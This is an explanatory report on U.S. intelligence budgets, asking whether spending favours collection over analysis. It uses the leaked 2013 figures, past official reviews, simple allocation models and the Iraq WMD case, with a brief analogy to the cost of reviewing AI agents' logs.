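# Why Intelligence Budgets Favor Collection over Analysis, and Whether AI-Run Organizations Would Do the Same

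## What an intelligence budget pays for

For more than fifty years, official reviewers of United States intelligence have complained that spending on gathering information grows faster than spending on interpreting it. Intelligence here means information about foreign governments, armed groups and other possible threats. Officials gather and interpret it to guide decisions on defense, foreign policy and security. Eighteen U.S. agencies and offices, together called the intelligence community, do this work, and Congress gives them roughly a hundred billion dollars a year.

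Collection is the gathering of raw information from satellites, intercepted communications, human sources or public material. Analysis, which budget documents call "analysis and production", is judging what that information means and writing it up for decision-makers. Intelligence budgets also pay for a good deal of work between the two.

### One satellite image, from request to judgment

Suppose a State Department official wants to know whether a foreign navy has begun building a second submarine at a certain shipyard. Satellites have limited time over any region and serve many customers, so someone has to decide whether to photograph this shipyard ahead of other places. This decision is called tasking. For imagery, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) makes it by weighing the request against others.

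The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) buys and operates the satellites. When one passes over the shipyard, it records the scene and sends the data to a ground station. Most of the cost of this stage, called collection, came years earlier, when the NRO paid contractors to design, build and launch the satellite.

The satellite sends down raw data that no official could use. Computers turn the data into an image and match it to a place on the map. An imagery specialist at NGA then compares the image with older ones of the same shipyard, measures the objects in the construction hall and notes that two hull sections have appeared since March. This work of turning raw data into something an analyst can use is called processing and exploitation. For an intercepted phone call, it would mean decryption and translation. The line between this stage and the next, analysis, is blurred, and the specialist's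 job title is usually "imagery analyst". This makes it hard to separate spending on the two stages.

The two hull sections in the image could belong to a new submarine or to one under repair. An analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), or at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) if the question is mainly military, compares the image with intercepted messages, a report from a human source and perhaps the shipyard's published hiring notices. The analyst then gives the first answer to the question, which is that a second submarine is probably under construction, and states how confident they are.

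Dissemination is the delivery of the result to the people who need it. The Aspin-Brown commission, which reviewed the intelligence agencies in the mid-1990s, heard from senior officers and intelligence officials about systems that duplicated one another or could not work together. Its chapter *The Need for an Effective Budget Structure and Process* (1996) gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War, when imagery was hard to deliver because several programs had each paid for their own delivery systems without coordinating them.

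Officials call the systems and work that make satellite images usable TPED, for tasking, processing, exploitation and dissemination. The term leaves out collection because a different agency buys the satellites separately. Real cases are also less orderly than the shipyard example, because an analyst who doubts an image asks for another, and the process starts again at tasking.

### The agencies and their disciplines

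Professionals sort intelligence collection into disciplines by how the information is obtained. Signals intelligence, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Imagery intelligence comes mostly from satellites and aircraft. Human intelligence comes from people, chiefly foreign sources whom CIA officers recruit in secret, though military attachés also report what they learn openly. Measurement and signature intelligence covers physical traces that are neither messages nor pictures, such as the evidence a foreign nuclear test leaves. Open-source intelligence comes from sources such as newspapers, broadcasts and public records. Collection that relies on satellites, antennas and other sensors is called technical collection.

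The agencies do not correspond one to one with either the disciplines or the stages. The NRO's satellites take pictures and intercept signals. The CIA runs human sources and employs many analysts. DIA does military analysis, but the budget program under its director has also paid for attachés, secret human collection and some technical sensors.

Budgets were tangled in the same way in the 1990s. The Aspin-Brown commission calculated how much of each discipline's national spending a single manager budgeted. A low figure in the table below means that several managers were paying for the same kind of work from different programs.

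| Discipline | What it gathers | Lead manager the commission proposed | Share that one manager budgeted in 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery | Pictures from satellites and aircraft | Head of a new imagery agency, today's NGA | 3% |
| Signals | Communications and electronic emissions | Director of NSA | 52% |
| Measurement and signature | Physical traces, such as those of nuclear tests | Director of DIA | 87% |
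| Secret human sources | Reports from recruited agents | A deputy director for the CIA | 96% |

The commission concluded from these figures that if nobody holds the whole imagery budget, nobody is in a good position to cut a wasteful imagery project or move its money to the people who interpret the pictures. Despite heavy spending on technical collection, the agencies also could not process all the data their existing systems brought in. The commission attributed this partly to funding collection and processing through different programs.

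### Two budgets

Two main programs fund U.S. intelligence. The National Intelligence Program pays for work that serves policymakers or more than one department, and the Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that commanders need for their own operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives satellite imagery as an example of national program spending, since several agencies use it. The national program also funds all of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence community, as well as the strategic work of the NSA and other agencies inside larger departments.

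The national and military intelligence budgets overlap. A project that serves both policymakers and troops can draw on both, and the directors of NSA, NGA, NRO and DIA each manage money from both. Before 2004, the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA, managed the national budget, then called the National Foreign Intelligence Program. In that year's reforms, Congress renamed the program and put it under a new Director of National Intelligence with more authority over the money.

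Congress appropriated $78.1 billion to the national program for fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's trade-press report *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The military program received $30.9 billion, according to the same outlet's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*, for a total of $109 billion. For 2027 the administration has requested about $82 billion for the national program and $50 billion for the military program. The military request is some 62 percent above the 2026 appropriation.

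Over a longer period the growth looks more modest. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* (2024) gives the combined total for both programs as $92.5 billion in 2007 and $104.3 billion in 2023, in 2025 dollars, with a peak of $110.5 billion in 2010. The total has stayed near 11 percent of national defense spending. These figures also leave out some collection, because the military program does not pay for weapons or aircraft that gather information but mainly serve another purpose. For that reason, it excludes the Reaper drone, which watches targets and also strikes them.

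For the complaint that budgets favor collection, how the national program divides its money matters more than the total. Program managers draw up their own budgets within guidance from the Director of National Intelligence. Many programs are organized around capabilities named for ways of collecting, such as signals or geospatial intelligence. Analysis has mostly been funded inside programs that also pay for many other things. In 1996, three small programs funded only analysis, at the State, Treasury and Energy departments, and together they made up less than half of one percent of the national budget. Most analysts worked at the CIA and in military intelligence, so that figure indicates little about total spending on analysis, but it does show how seldom analysis had its own budget.

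### What "bias" means

The Aspin-Brown commission said program managers have to choose where the next dollar goes, and its first example was whether to spend more on collection or on processing. In this report, a budget is biased toward collection if it allots more to collection than a planner who cared only about useful knowledge would allot from the same total.

The planner in this definition is imaginary. Satellites cost far more than analysts, so a sensible planner might give collection most of the money, and a lopsided split is not by itself evidence of bias. The definition also doesn't require bad faith, since every manager could act reasonably and the overall budget could still be wrong. It counts processing and exploitation, along with analysis, as alternatives to collection, because an agency that hires more analysts but leaves its intercepts untranslated has not solved the problem.

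The definition needs care because the backlog the commission reported is a reason to suspect bias but doesn't prove it. A biased budget would leave data unprocessed, but so could bad coordination, even if the overall proportions were right. The commission blamed the way the budget scattered related work among programs.

The same definition applies outside government. A company that runs AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in a series of steps, must divide its money between storing records of what the agents do and paying people to read them. Like an intelligence agency, it can spend too much on storage and too little on reading.

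### Why the public sees only totals

Until 2007, even the total for the national program was normally secret. George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, announced figures of $26.6 billion for 1997 and $26.7 billion for 1998, and the disclosures then stopped. The Congressional Research Service reproduces his argument against publication, which was that foreign governments could learn from yearly increases or cuts how Congress rated the country's intelligence effort, and use that knowledge to redirect their attempts to frustrate American collection.

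The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 thought that the total intelligence budget revealed little about sources and methods. It wanted the intelligence agencies to disclose less than the armed forces do, but it warned that "when even aggregate categorical numbers remain hidden, it is hard to judge priorities". A reader would need numbers by category to compare spending on collection with spending on analysis.

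Congress adopted only the narrower recommendation. A 2007 law requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish the amount appropriated to the national program within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, unless the President judges that doing so would damage national security. A 2010 law also requires disclosure of the amount requested for the coming year. No law requires disclosure of a figure for the military program, but the Defense Department has published one since 2010.

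Almost everything below those totals is classified. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives the latest request and rules out any further disclosure of classified budget information from the program. *Senate Report 119-51*, which accompanied the intelligence bill for fiscal year 2026, states that classification also prevents the Senate intelligence committee from disclosing details, apart from some limited unclassified sums.

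Bills introduced in Congress in 2014, 2015, 2018 and 2019 would have made more of the budget public by requiring the President to publish the amount requested for each agency. None became law, and the figures would have only partly shown whether spending favors collection over analysis. The NRO's figure would be a fair guide to spending on satellites, but the CIA's would combine spending on the officers who recruit sources with spending on the analysts who read their reports, and the NSA's would combine interception with translation.

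Most of what outsiders know about the split therefore concerns the United States, where the government has declassified reviews going back to the early 1970s. Newspapers also published one year's budget, broken down by category, after a leak in 2013.

Britain publishes no comparable split in its main intelligence account. HM Treasury's *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025) covers the domestic security service MI5, the foreign intelligence service SIS and the signals agency GCHQ together. They spent £5.2 billion in the year to March 2025, up from about £4.9 billion the year before. The Treasury divides this only into £3.8 billion of resource spending, broadly the cost of running the agencies, and £1.4 billion of capital spending, or investment. It omits the usual line-by-line note, citing national security. Each agency's full accounts go to the government's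 auditor and the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee but are not published.

The capital figure is a poor substitute for a collection figure. It would include both an office building for analysts and an antenna, but not the wages of the people who run the antenna, which count as resource spending. Much of Britain's analysis happens outside these three agencies, in the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence, so even a full breakdown of the £5.2 billion would not cover it.

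## How much goes to collection and how much to analysis

In August 2013 the Washington Post published figures from a top-secret budget summary that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The summary set out the National Intelligence Program's request for fiscal year 2013, when the intelligence community had 16 members (it now has 18). The agencies requested about four dollars for collection for every dollar for analysis. The government has released no such breakdown for any recent year, so a good deal of the public argument relies on this one ratio.

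*Revealed* (Gellman and Miller, 2013), the Post's own account of the leak, describes a 178-page summary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* reports that the Post withheld about 90 percent of the budget book because it contained sensitive details throughout. The Post printed only summary tables and charts, so outsiders can see how much money each category received, but mostly not the rules officials used to decide what belonged in it. The leak was still far more informative than the previous one, in 1994, when a House committee accidentally published the national and military intelligence totals and the size of the CIA's budget.

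### The four categories

The published tables divide the $52.6 billion by purpose. Dark Reading (2013), a computer-security news site, lists what collection, processing and analysis each cover. Pew Research Center's *Chart of the Week* (2013) puts the fourth category (management, facilities and support) at more than $14 billion. Subtracting the other three from the total leaves about $15 billion, so the actual figure is probably a little below $15 billion. The last column of the table excludes support and divides the remaining $37.6 billion among the other three categories.

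| Category | What it counts | Request for 2013 | Share of total | Share without support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Satellites, electronic surveillance, human sources | $25.3 billion | 48% | 67% |
| Processing and exploitation | Filtering, decoding, translating broadcasts, processing images, storing and retrieving data | $6.1 billion | 12% | 16% |
| Analysis | Combining material and writing reports for the president and policymakers | $6.2 billion | 12% | 16% |
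| Management, facilities and support | Costs that the agencies did not assign to the other three | $14 to $15 billion | 27–29% | – |

The four-to-one ratio comes from dividing the $25.3 billion spent on collection by the $6.2 billion spent on analysis, which gives 4.1. This counts only the final stage of handling the data. A better test of whether the agencies collect more than they can use is to compare collection with everything that happens to the data afterward. Processing and analysis together came to $12.3 billion, so that ratio is about two to one.

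The processing category covers storing data as well as decoding and translating it, so money spent keeping intercepts that nobody ever reads would count as processing.

### Do machines take the money?

The 2013 budget request partly supports the obvious explanation for the gap, which is that satellites and antennas are expensive and analysts are comparatively cheap.

The CIA, which does much of its collecting through people, made the largest request, $14.7 billion. The NSA asked for $10.8 billion and the NRO, which buys the satellites, $10.3 billion. The Daily Dot, working from the Post's charts, reported that the NSA's collection budget was $2.5 billion and that the CIA spent almost five times as much on collection. That puts the CIA's collection spending at around $12 billion, nearly half of the program's total for collection.

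Some of the $12 billion had little to do with gathering information. The CIA requested more than $2.6 billion for covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad. According to Gellman and Miller, this money would pay for drone operations over Pakistan and Yemen, Afghan and African militias, and efforts to damage Iran's nuclear program. A diagram by Grandjean that redraws the Post's figures lists covert action under collection. One diagram is thin evidence, but the CIA's total budget also supports counting it there. If covert action were a separate item, the two would together take up $14.6 billion of the CIA's $14.7 billion, leaving too little for the $660 million that, according to Dark Reading, the CIA planned to spend on analysis.

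Excluding covert action, the CIA's collection budget comes to roughly $9.4 billion. The agency also planned to spend $690 million on computer network operations, which means breaking into foreign systems to steal information or do damage. If the collection budget also included that money, about $8.7 billion remains. The CIA could have spent at most that much on recruiting and running human sources, because the $8.7 billion also had to cover any other technical collection the agency did itself.

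Collection outside the CIA came to about $13 billion. The NRO and NSA did most of it, so it was mainly technical, though the program under DIA's director has also paid for attachés and secret agents. By this rough estimate, technical collection made up about half of all collection and a quarter of the whole program. It was the largest single expense, but it doesn't fully explain the gap between collection and analysis. If Congress had cut covert action and all collection outside the CIA, the CIA's remaining $9.4 billion would still have been one and a half times the entire community's spending on analysis.

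Even so, Gellman and Miller conclude from the same document that the agencies had, if anything, come to depend more on high-tech surveillance where they lacked human sources. Their example is North Korea, which the United States had nearly surrounded with sensors, though its analysts still knew virtually nothing about what Kim Jong-un intended.

The ratio also differs between agencies. The NSA, which specializes in interception, planned to spend $2.5 billion on collection, $1.6 billion on processing and $1.5 billion on analysis. Its ratio of collection to analysis was about 1.7 to one, and it planned to spend more on processing and analysis combined than on collection. According to the Daily Dot, no agency spent more on analysis than the NSA, so the CIA spent at most about $1.5 billion on it. Even excluding covert action, the CIA therefore spent more than five times as much on collection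 as on analysis.

Part of this contrast comes from which agency pays for the equipment. The NRO's request included $1.38 billion for technology and staff that intercept communications, which doesn't appear in the NSA's budget. Adding it to the NSA's own collection budget raises signals collection to about $3.9 billion and the ratio to 2.6 to one, still well below the CIA's.

### Counting people instead of dollars

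Spending is a poor measure of effort because collection requires expensive equipment such as satellites, while analysis spending goes mostly to salaries. Staff counts for each stage would help by showing how many analysts there are for each collector.

Gellman and Miller report 107,035 employees for the whole community and 21,575 for the CIA, up from about 17,000 a decade earlier. Neither figure separates analysts from collectors. Dividing the budget by the staff gives about $490,000 per employee across the community and $680,000 at the CIA. These amounts cover contractors, hardware, buildings and, at the CIA, payments to foreign partners, as well as salaries. The CIA's figure is well above the $440,000 for the rest of the community, even though the rest includes the agency that buys the satellites. Covert action probably accounts for part of the difference.

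A small share of the budget could employ a fairly large share of the workforce. Suppose an analyst cost $200,000 a year in pay, benefits, training and software, an unofficial figure chosen for illustration. Then $6.2 billion, 12 percent of the community's money, would employ 31,000 people, or 29 percent of its workforce. The staff share would be larger if analysts cost less, and smaller if much of the money went to contractors or computing.

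Support costs also depend on staffing, because office space, personnel departments and security clearances grow with the number of employees, while satellites need none of these. If 29 percent of the roughly $15 billion in support served analysts, the full cost of analysis would be about $10.5 billion, or 20 percent of the program. The published 12 percent may therefore understate what the government spends on analysis, though this calculation rests on an assumed staff number.

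### Costs that sit in the wrong column

A sensible reader might still hope that the three working categories are at least clean. They aren't, and the errors run in both directions.

Satellite programs are one reason the split between collection and analysis is hard to measure. Dark Reading reports a single NRO budget line of $2.12 billion to "gather and process imagery from government satellites". A ground station does both when it receives a satellite's signal and turns it into a picture, and the agency that buys the satellite may well pay for the station. If officials counted the whole line as collection, they included some processing and made the split look more lopsided than it was.

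Open-source spending is also hard to classify, though the sums are smaller. The CIA and the General Defense Intelligence Program, DIA's share of the national budget, planned to spend $620 million on processing publicly available material from newspapers, radio, television and the internet. Finding a foreign broadcast is collection and translating it is processing, but the same office may do both, so counting the whole sum as either one would be partly wrong.

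The Daily Dot put the NSA's analysis budget at $1.5 billion, while Dark Reading, reporting on the same leak, put it at $650 million. The larger number most likely comes from the four broad categories, and the smaller one from a finer list of expenses that also includes items such as network operations. If so, the broad categories count more activities as analysis, and anyone quoting a single agency's analysis budget should check which list it comes from. The CIA's $660 million for analysis appears beside the NSA's smaller figure, so the CIA's analysis spending under the broad categories was probably higher.

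Computing is even harder to assign to a single stage. The agencies planned to spend $4.7 billion, about 9 percent of the program, on enterprise information technology, meaning the networks and computers that whole organizations share. The NSA's part of that was $1.59 billion, according to Dark Reading. The same network carries both raw intercepts and analysts' drafts, so any division of its cost between stages is somewhat arbitrary.

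The largest unassigned sum is support. At the NSA, management, facilities and support came to $5.3 billion, almost half the agency's budget. The Daily Dot presumes that this included the Utah Data Center, which was then nearing completion. If so, the NSA counted a building meant to hold data as overhead, and its published collection and processing lines left out one of the larger costs of having all that data. The NSA also planned to spend $48.6 million, less than half of one percent of its budget, on research into "coping with information overload". That figure gives some idea of how small its effort to find new methods was, but its $1.6 billion processing line is a better measure of how much it spent on handling data.

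The next table shows how much these choices affect the result. Each row recalculates the 2013 ratio under a different rule.

| How one counts | Collection | Set against | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, against analysis alone | $25.3 billion | $6.2 billion | 4.1 to 1 |
| Leaving out covert action | $22.7 billion | $6.2 billion | 3.7 to 1 |
| Adding processing to analysis | $25.3 billion | $12.3 billion | 2.1 to 1 |
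| Adding processing and leaving out covert action | $22.7 billion | $12.3 billion | 1.8 to 1 |
| The same, with the NRO's whole imagery line moved to processing | $20.6 billion | $14.4 billion | 1.4 to 1 |
| Charging all support to collection, against analysis alone | $40.3 billion | $6.2 billion | 6.5 to 1 |

Two of these rows deliberately make unrealistic assumptions, one that the NRO's imagery line was all processing and the other that analysts used no offices. Collection still gets more money than the later stages under every rule in the table. To reverse the order, one would have to start from the case most generous to the later stages, where the ratio is 1.4 to one, and also assign them more than 70 percent of all support costs, which seems very unlikely. The claim that the agencies spend more on collecting information than on using it therefore looks secure, but "four to one" is only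 one of several defensible estimates of the ratio.

### What the 2013 figures leave out

The $52.6 billion was a request that the agencies sent to the congressional intelligence committees in February 2012. The Congressional Research Service reports that automatic spending cuts later reduced the national program for that budget year from $52.7 billion to $49.0 billion. The leaked tables don't show how the $3.7 billion cut was divided among the categories. The shares therefore describe planned spending, and news reports that call the figures money "spent" are slightly wrong.

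The tables also exclude the Military Intelligence Program, which received $18.6 billion in 2013 after the same cuts. That was more than a quarter of the two programs' combined $67.6 billion. Military intelligence includes many sensors that serve commanders in the field, but also the staff who interpret the sensors' data, so its ratio of collection to analysis could be higher or lower than the national program's.

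The year matters too. Gellman and Miller report that the 2013 request was about twice the estimated size of the 2001 budget after inflation. In the decade between, the CIA had set up secret prisons, taken up armed drones and greatly expanded its counterterrorism center. Its large share of collection reflects that period, so it would be risky to assume the same pattern for the 1990s, or for a year in which the government cares more about Chinese missile factories than about militant groups in Yemen.

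The fastest budget growth among the major agencies between 2004 and 2013 came at NGA, which mostly works on the use of images. Pew Research Center reports that the budget of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Program, which pays for NGA, rose 108 percent over that period, while the CIA's rose 56 percent. The Daily Dot gives a rise of 53 percent for the NSA. These figures are at best suggestive evidence that collection didn't simply crowd out everything else, because an agency's budget covers several stages of intelligence work. At NGA, Dark Reading lists $930 million for analysis and $1.02 billion for enterprise computing.

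### The missing figure for 1971, and today's totals

In March 1971 the White House's Office of Management and Budget finished *A Review of the Intelligence Community*, usually called the Schlesinger review after James Schlesinger, who led it. The review argued that the growth of raw information had become a substitute for better analysis, and it supported the point with the share of the 1972 intelligence budget that would go to collection. Censors blacked out that share and the table behind it in the copy the CIA released in 2006, so that copy can't supply the early figure needed for a comparison over fifty years.

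The State Department has published a fuller text in *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume II*, part of its documentary history of American diplomacy. *Reading the Riot Act*, an article on the review's history, calls this text "virtually intact". The volume is the place to look for the number, although its editors also withhold some passages from other documents.

Even an uncensored percentage would be hard to compare with the 2013 figure. OMB found that nearly every major part of the community took part in nearly every kind of collection and in production, its word for analysis. It also complained that the old lines between military and civilian intelligence, and between tactical and national intelligence, had broken down. Officials in 1971 had the same trouble sorting expenses as officials in 2013, and there is no reason to think both groups sorted them the same way. A higher or lower share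 in 1971 could reflect different bookkeeping as easily as different priorities.

For the years since 2013, the public has only totals, with no official division between collection and analysis. The administration requested $73.4 billion for the national program and $28.2 billion for the military program for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. For 2026, Congress appropriated $78.1 billion and $30.9 billion.

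Adjusted for inflation, the program is about as large as it was around the time of the leak. The Congressional Research Service converts the 2012 appropriation of $53.9 billion to $71.2 billion in 2025 dollars, within about 3 percent of the 2025 request. If the 2013 shares still applied, the 2026 appropriation would include about $38 billion for collection and $9 billion for analysis. These two figures are only illustrations, since a thirteen-year-old budget is a weak basis for estimating current spending.

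## When a large share for collection is justified

The four-to-one ratio in the 2013 budget request can't show whether the money was badly divided, because it compares totals, while a planner has to decide where to add or cut money. A spy satellite can reportedly cost a billion dollars or more, according to The Space Review's *In defense of the beleaguered spysat*. At the $200,000 a year per analyst assumed earlier, a billion dollars would employ 500 analysts for ten years. The planner needs to know which purchase would add more useful knowledge.

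Economists call the value that one more dollar would add its marginal value. A budget is well divided when a dollar's marginal value is the same in collection and analysis. If it is higher in analysis, the planner should move money there from collection until the two are equal. Moving money closes the gap because both activities have diminishing returns. A second analyst studying the same shipyard adds less than the first, and so does a second photograph taken on the same day.

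Two small models show what the test implies. All the numbers in them are invented.

### When analysts are the bottleneck

Suppose an agency has $100 million, and each batch of images costs $4 million to collect and $1 million to analyze. A batch is useful only if the agency does both, so the agency's output is the smaller of the number of batches it collects and the number its analysts can handle.

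| Collection | Analysis | Batches collected | Batches analysts can handle | Useful batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $72 million | $28 million | 18 | 28 | 18 |
| $80 million | $20 million | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| $88 million | $12 million | 22 | 12 | 12 |

The best budget here gives collection four times as much as analysis, only because a batch costs four times as much to collect as to analyze. Moving $8 million from analysis to collection buys two more batches that nobody can analyze and removes the staff who could have analyzed eight others, so output falls by 40 percent. Moving $8 million the other way reduces output by only 10 percent. Underfunding the cheaper stage does more damage per dollar because $1 million pays for analyzing a whole batch but for collecting only a quarter of one.

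At the best split, one more dollar for either stage alone would add nothing, because the other stage would limit output. The marginal test is therefore whether moving money from one stage to the other would increase output, and new money has to be split between them in the same four-to-one proportion.

The best split also depends on prices. If cheaper satellites cut the cost of collecting a batch to $2 million, the best split becomes two to one, and the agency can collect and analyze 33 batches. If it kept the old split, which was right at the old price, it would collect 40 batches and analyze only 20.

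### When analysis can make up for missing data

In the first model, surplus images are worthless. Real agencies have some room to substitute, since a skilled analyst can get more out of a few poor images and a sharper image needs less interpretation. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with the formula

V = C^a × A^(1−a)

Here V is the value of the intelligence, C is spending on collection and A is spending on analysis. The weight of collection, a, is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.8, spending 1 percent more on collection raises V by about 0.8 percent, and spending 1 percent more on analysis raises it by about 0.2 percent.

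An extra dollar for collection adds a × V/C, and an extra dollar for analysis adds (1−a) × V/A. The best split makes these equal, which happens when C/A = a/(1−a), so collection's best share of the budget is a. If the weight a is 0.8, the best share is 80 percent. The next table shows what an agency loses by spending 80 percent on collection when the true weight is different.

| Weight of collection (a) | Best split | Value lost by spending 80/20 |
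|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50/50 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 60/40 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 70/30 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 80/20 | none |
| 0.9 | 90/10 | 4% |

A split ten points away from the best one lowers output by only 3 or 4 percent, which would be hard to notice in an agency's results. An extra dollar can still be worth much more on one side than the other. If a is 0.6 and collection gets 80 percent of the budget, a dollar buys about 2.7 times as much in analysis as in collection. A reviewer could therefore be right that new money should go to analysis, even though the budget delivers 90 percent of what it could.

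Nobody can infer *a*, the weight on collection, from a budget, because concluding that *a* is 0.8 when collection gets 80 percent assumes that the budget is right. The models also differ on the effect of cheaper satellites, because in the second one the best share for collection stays at *a* whatever a satellite costs. In practice, the question is how far analysis can make up for missing data, and in several situations it can't do so very well.

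### The case for collection

In the 1960s the CIA could not get an agent into China's nuclear program, and no Chinese insider volunteered, so the agency had to rely on satellites and other technical means. The Space Review uses this case to answer critics who say that satellites crowd out human spies. It also argues that the two hardly compete for money, since everything the CIA pays its human sources worldwide probably wouldn't cover half the cost of a satellite. For a target like China's program, no number of analysts could have replaced the sensors, and sensors are expensive. That justifies a large collection budget but doesn't establish how large it should be.

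Stored data can also become valuable later. Khalid al-Midhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, lived in California in the first half of 2000. The NSA intercepted some of his conversations with people in an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen during that period, but didn't know he was in San Diego. The NSA's *The National Security Agency* (2013) attributes this to the agency lacking his U.S. phone number and the tools and database to search for such connections. The agency had an interest in this explanation, because it was publicly defending its surveillance programs at the time, including its collection of American phone records. The case supports paying for search tools as much as it supports storing data, since the NSA already had the conversations.

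Storing records is worthwhile only if searchers can find enough of the ones that matter. As a rough example, suppose that storing a record costs one cent, that one record in a million later turns out to matter, and that each such record is worth $50,000. If searchers find every record that matters, the expected value of storing a record is five cents, which exceeds the cost. If they find only a tenth of them, the expected value drops to half a cent and storage loses money.

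Crises are another reason to spend heavily on sensors. *IC21*, a 1996 House Intelligence Committee staff study, explains that the agencies often collected much less than their systems could because they had built in spare capacity for emergencies. In quiet years, this spare capacity raises collection's share of spending without producing unread data. But people also run short in a crisis. During the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies had to send their experts in managing collection to the region just when their own offices needed them most.

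The committee's staff also mention the argument that, as a rule, only more data definitively settles disagreements between analysts. That is often true. If two analysts disagree about whether the hull sections in a shipyard belong to a new submarine or to one under repair, another photograph in three months will probably help more than further discussion.

### A task force that found no imbalance

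The committee's study favored moving money away from collection, but it also recorded a dissent from the Intelligence Capabilities Task Force, which had found collection and analysis "pretty well balanced" and thought that, if anything, collection might need slightly more emphasis. The task force also found that analysts and collectors largely agreed that program managers, left to themselves, had somehow built the right systems and collected the right material. It conceded that there were lasting gaps in coverage, and it saw a growing problem, which most analysts had not acknowledged, with countries that hide or disguise what they do.

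This is better evidence for the existing split than a collection agency's defense of its own budget, because analysts stood to gain from a finding of imbalance and many evidently didn't press for one. But the task force was judging how things had worked so far, and people who have spent years with one set of sensors may find it hard to say what they would have learned with fewer sensors and more colleagues.

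The House Intelligence Committee was more worried about the future. The intelligence budget had shrunk since 1992, but collection had taken smaller cuts than other activities, so its share had apparently grown. New systems were about to bring in far more data. The committee's staff reported that many people in Congress and the executive branch, including the committee itself, expected "more value for the marginal dollar" from processing, analysis and dissemination. Comparing what an extra dollar would add in each activity is the right test, though the staff supported their answer mostly with testimony and budget trends.

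The committee's chairman thought satellites could gather as much as planned for far less money, and that the savings could pay for better analysis, new kinds of collection or a smaller budget. He therefore considered the argument about balance beside the point. If he was right about the price, the government could fund more analysis without giving up any coverage. In the bottleneck model, collection's share should also fall.

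### How much better analysis can achieve

Moving money to analysis might not prevent the disasters that prompt calls for reform. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Richard Betts (1978) argued that no reorganization of analysis could abolish intelligence failure, because evidence is ambiguous, analysts hedge their judgments, and reforms decay once the crisis passes. He thought the major failures came mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates.

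One of his examples is the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel. The Israeli command had rated an attack more likely in May than in October. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May and lost the credibility to challenge his intelligence officers when he was right in October.

Betts was also skeptical of the usual remedies. E-International Relations, a website that publishes academic essays, summarizes his objections to two. If analysts always assume the worst, officials become less sensitive to real threats. If an agency assigns someone to argue against the majority, officials may dismiss even sound objections as a formality.

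His argument weakens the case for more analysts without strengthening the case for more satellites. In a passage quoted in the same essay, Betts wrote that collectors had "seldom" made the most crucial mistakes, analysts had made them occasionally and decision makers most often. If so, the bottleneck model needs a third stage, the time and attention of officials, and when that is the bottleneck, more satellites or analysts add little. Betts served briefly as a junior staff member of the National Security Council, which advises the president, and even he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work.

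Betts later gave collection a larger role, at least in one case. *Enemies of Intelligence*, Dujmovic's (2007) review of Betts's book of the same name, reports Betts's view that the main intelligence failure before September 11 was "insufficient collection of unambiguous information". This seems to conflict with an idea that *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) draws from Betts's work, that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure. Both can be true if the signals are there but ambiguous, in which case the agencies need clearer evidence, and more of the same kind won't help. Betts also warned that collecting as much as possible has drawbacks, including a loss of focus. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) describes his general view that maximizing any one function of intelligence damages the others.

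One reply to Betts is that money for analysis can be well spent even if it doesn't eliminate failure. It only has to do more good than the same money would do elsewhere, and he accepted that modest reforms could make errors less likely. Most intelligence questions are also more ordinary than whether a war will start next week. A book chapter from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence suggested that money to study how analysts reason could usefully come from some of the costlier collection programs. Such research is cheap compared with a satellite, so it wouldn't need to improve judgments very much to justify the transfer.

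### Iraq, where both stages failed

In October 2002 the intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear program and probably had chemical weapons, perhaps as much as 500 metric tons. After the invasion, investigators found no such stockpiles and no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear program after 1991. A presidential commission published its explanation of the errors in 2005.

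The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq starts with the agencies' failure to learn much about Iraq's weapons programs, even though the country had been a priority for years. Analysts "could not analyze data that they did not have". The commission's *Collection* chapter adds that the agencies had gathered far too little on many of the issues that mattered most, and that a failure to collect "turns analysis into guesswork".

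The commission was just as critical of the analysts, who had started with a reasonable guess that Iraq still had hidden weapons and come to treat it as fact. In effect, analysts demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons, and explained away contrary evidence as Iraqi deception. They also built new estimates on old ones without carrying over the earlier doubts. Almost everything the agencies knew about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission blamed analysts for not telling policymakers how little data they had, though not for the lack of data itself.

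The dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes tests the claim that only new data settles arguments. Before the war, most agencies believed that Iraq wanted the tubes for enriching uranium. The postwar search settled the matter, and the best explanation was that they were for artillery rockets. But the agencies already had strong evidence for this. The tubes matched, in size and material, those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army's rocket specialists had said the tubes were made too precisely for rockets, but they didn't know how precisely comparable rockets, including American ones, were made. Finding out would have cost almost nothing compared with any new sensor.

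In both models, extra collection is at worst useless, but in the Iraq case it probably made the estimate worse. Between 2001 and 2002 the agencies more than doubled their imaging of suspected Iraqi weapons sites, and the analysts didn't know how much it had increased. When they saw more activity in the pictures, they concluded that Iraq was doing more, though much of the apparent increase in activity may have come from the larger number of pictures.

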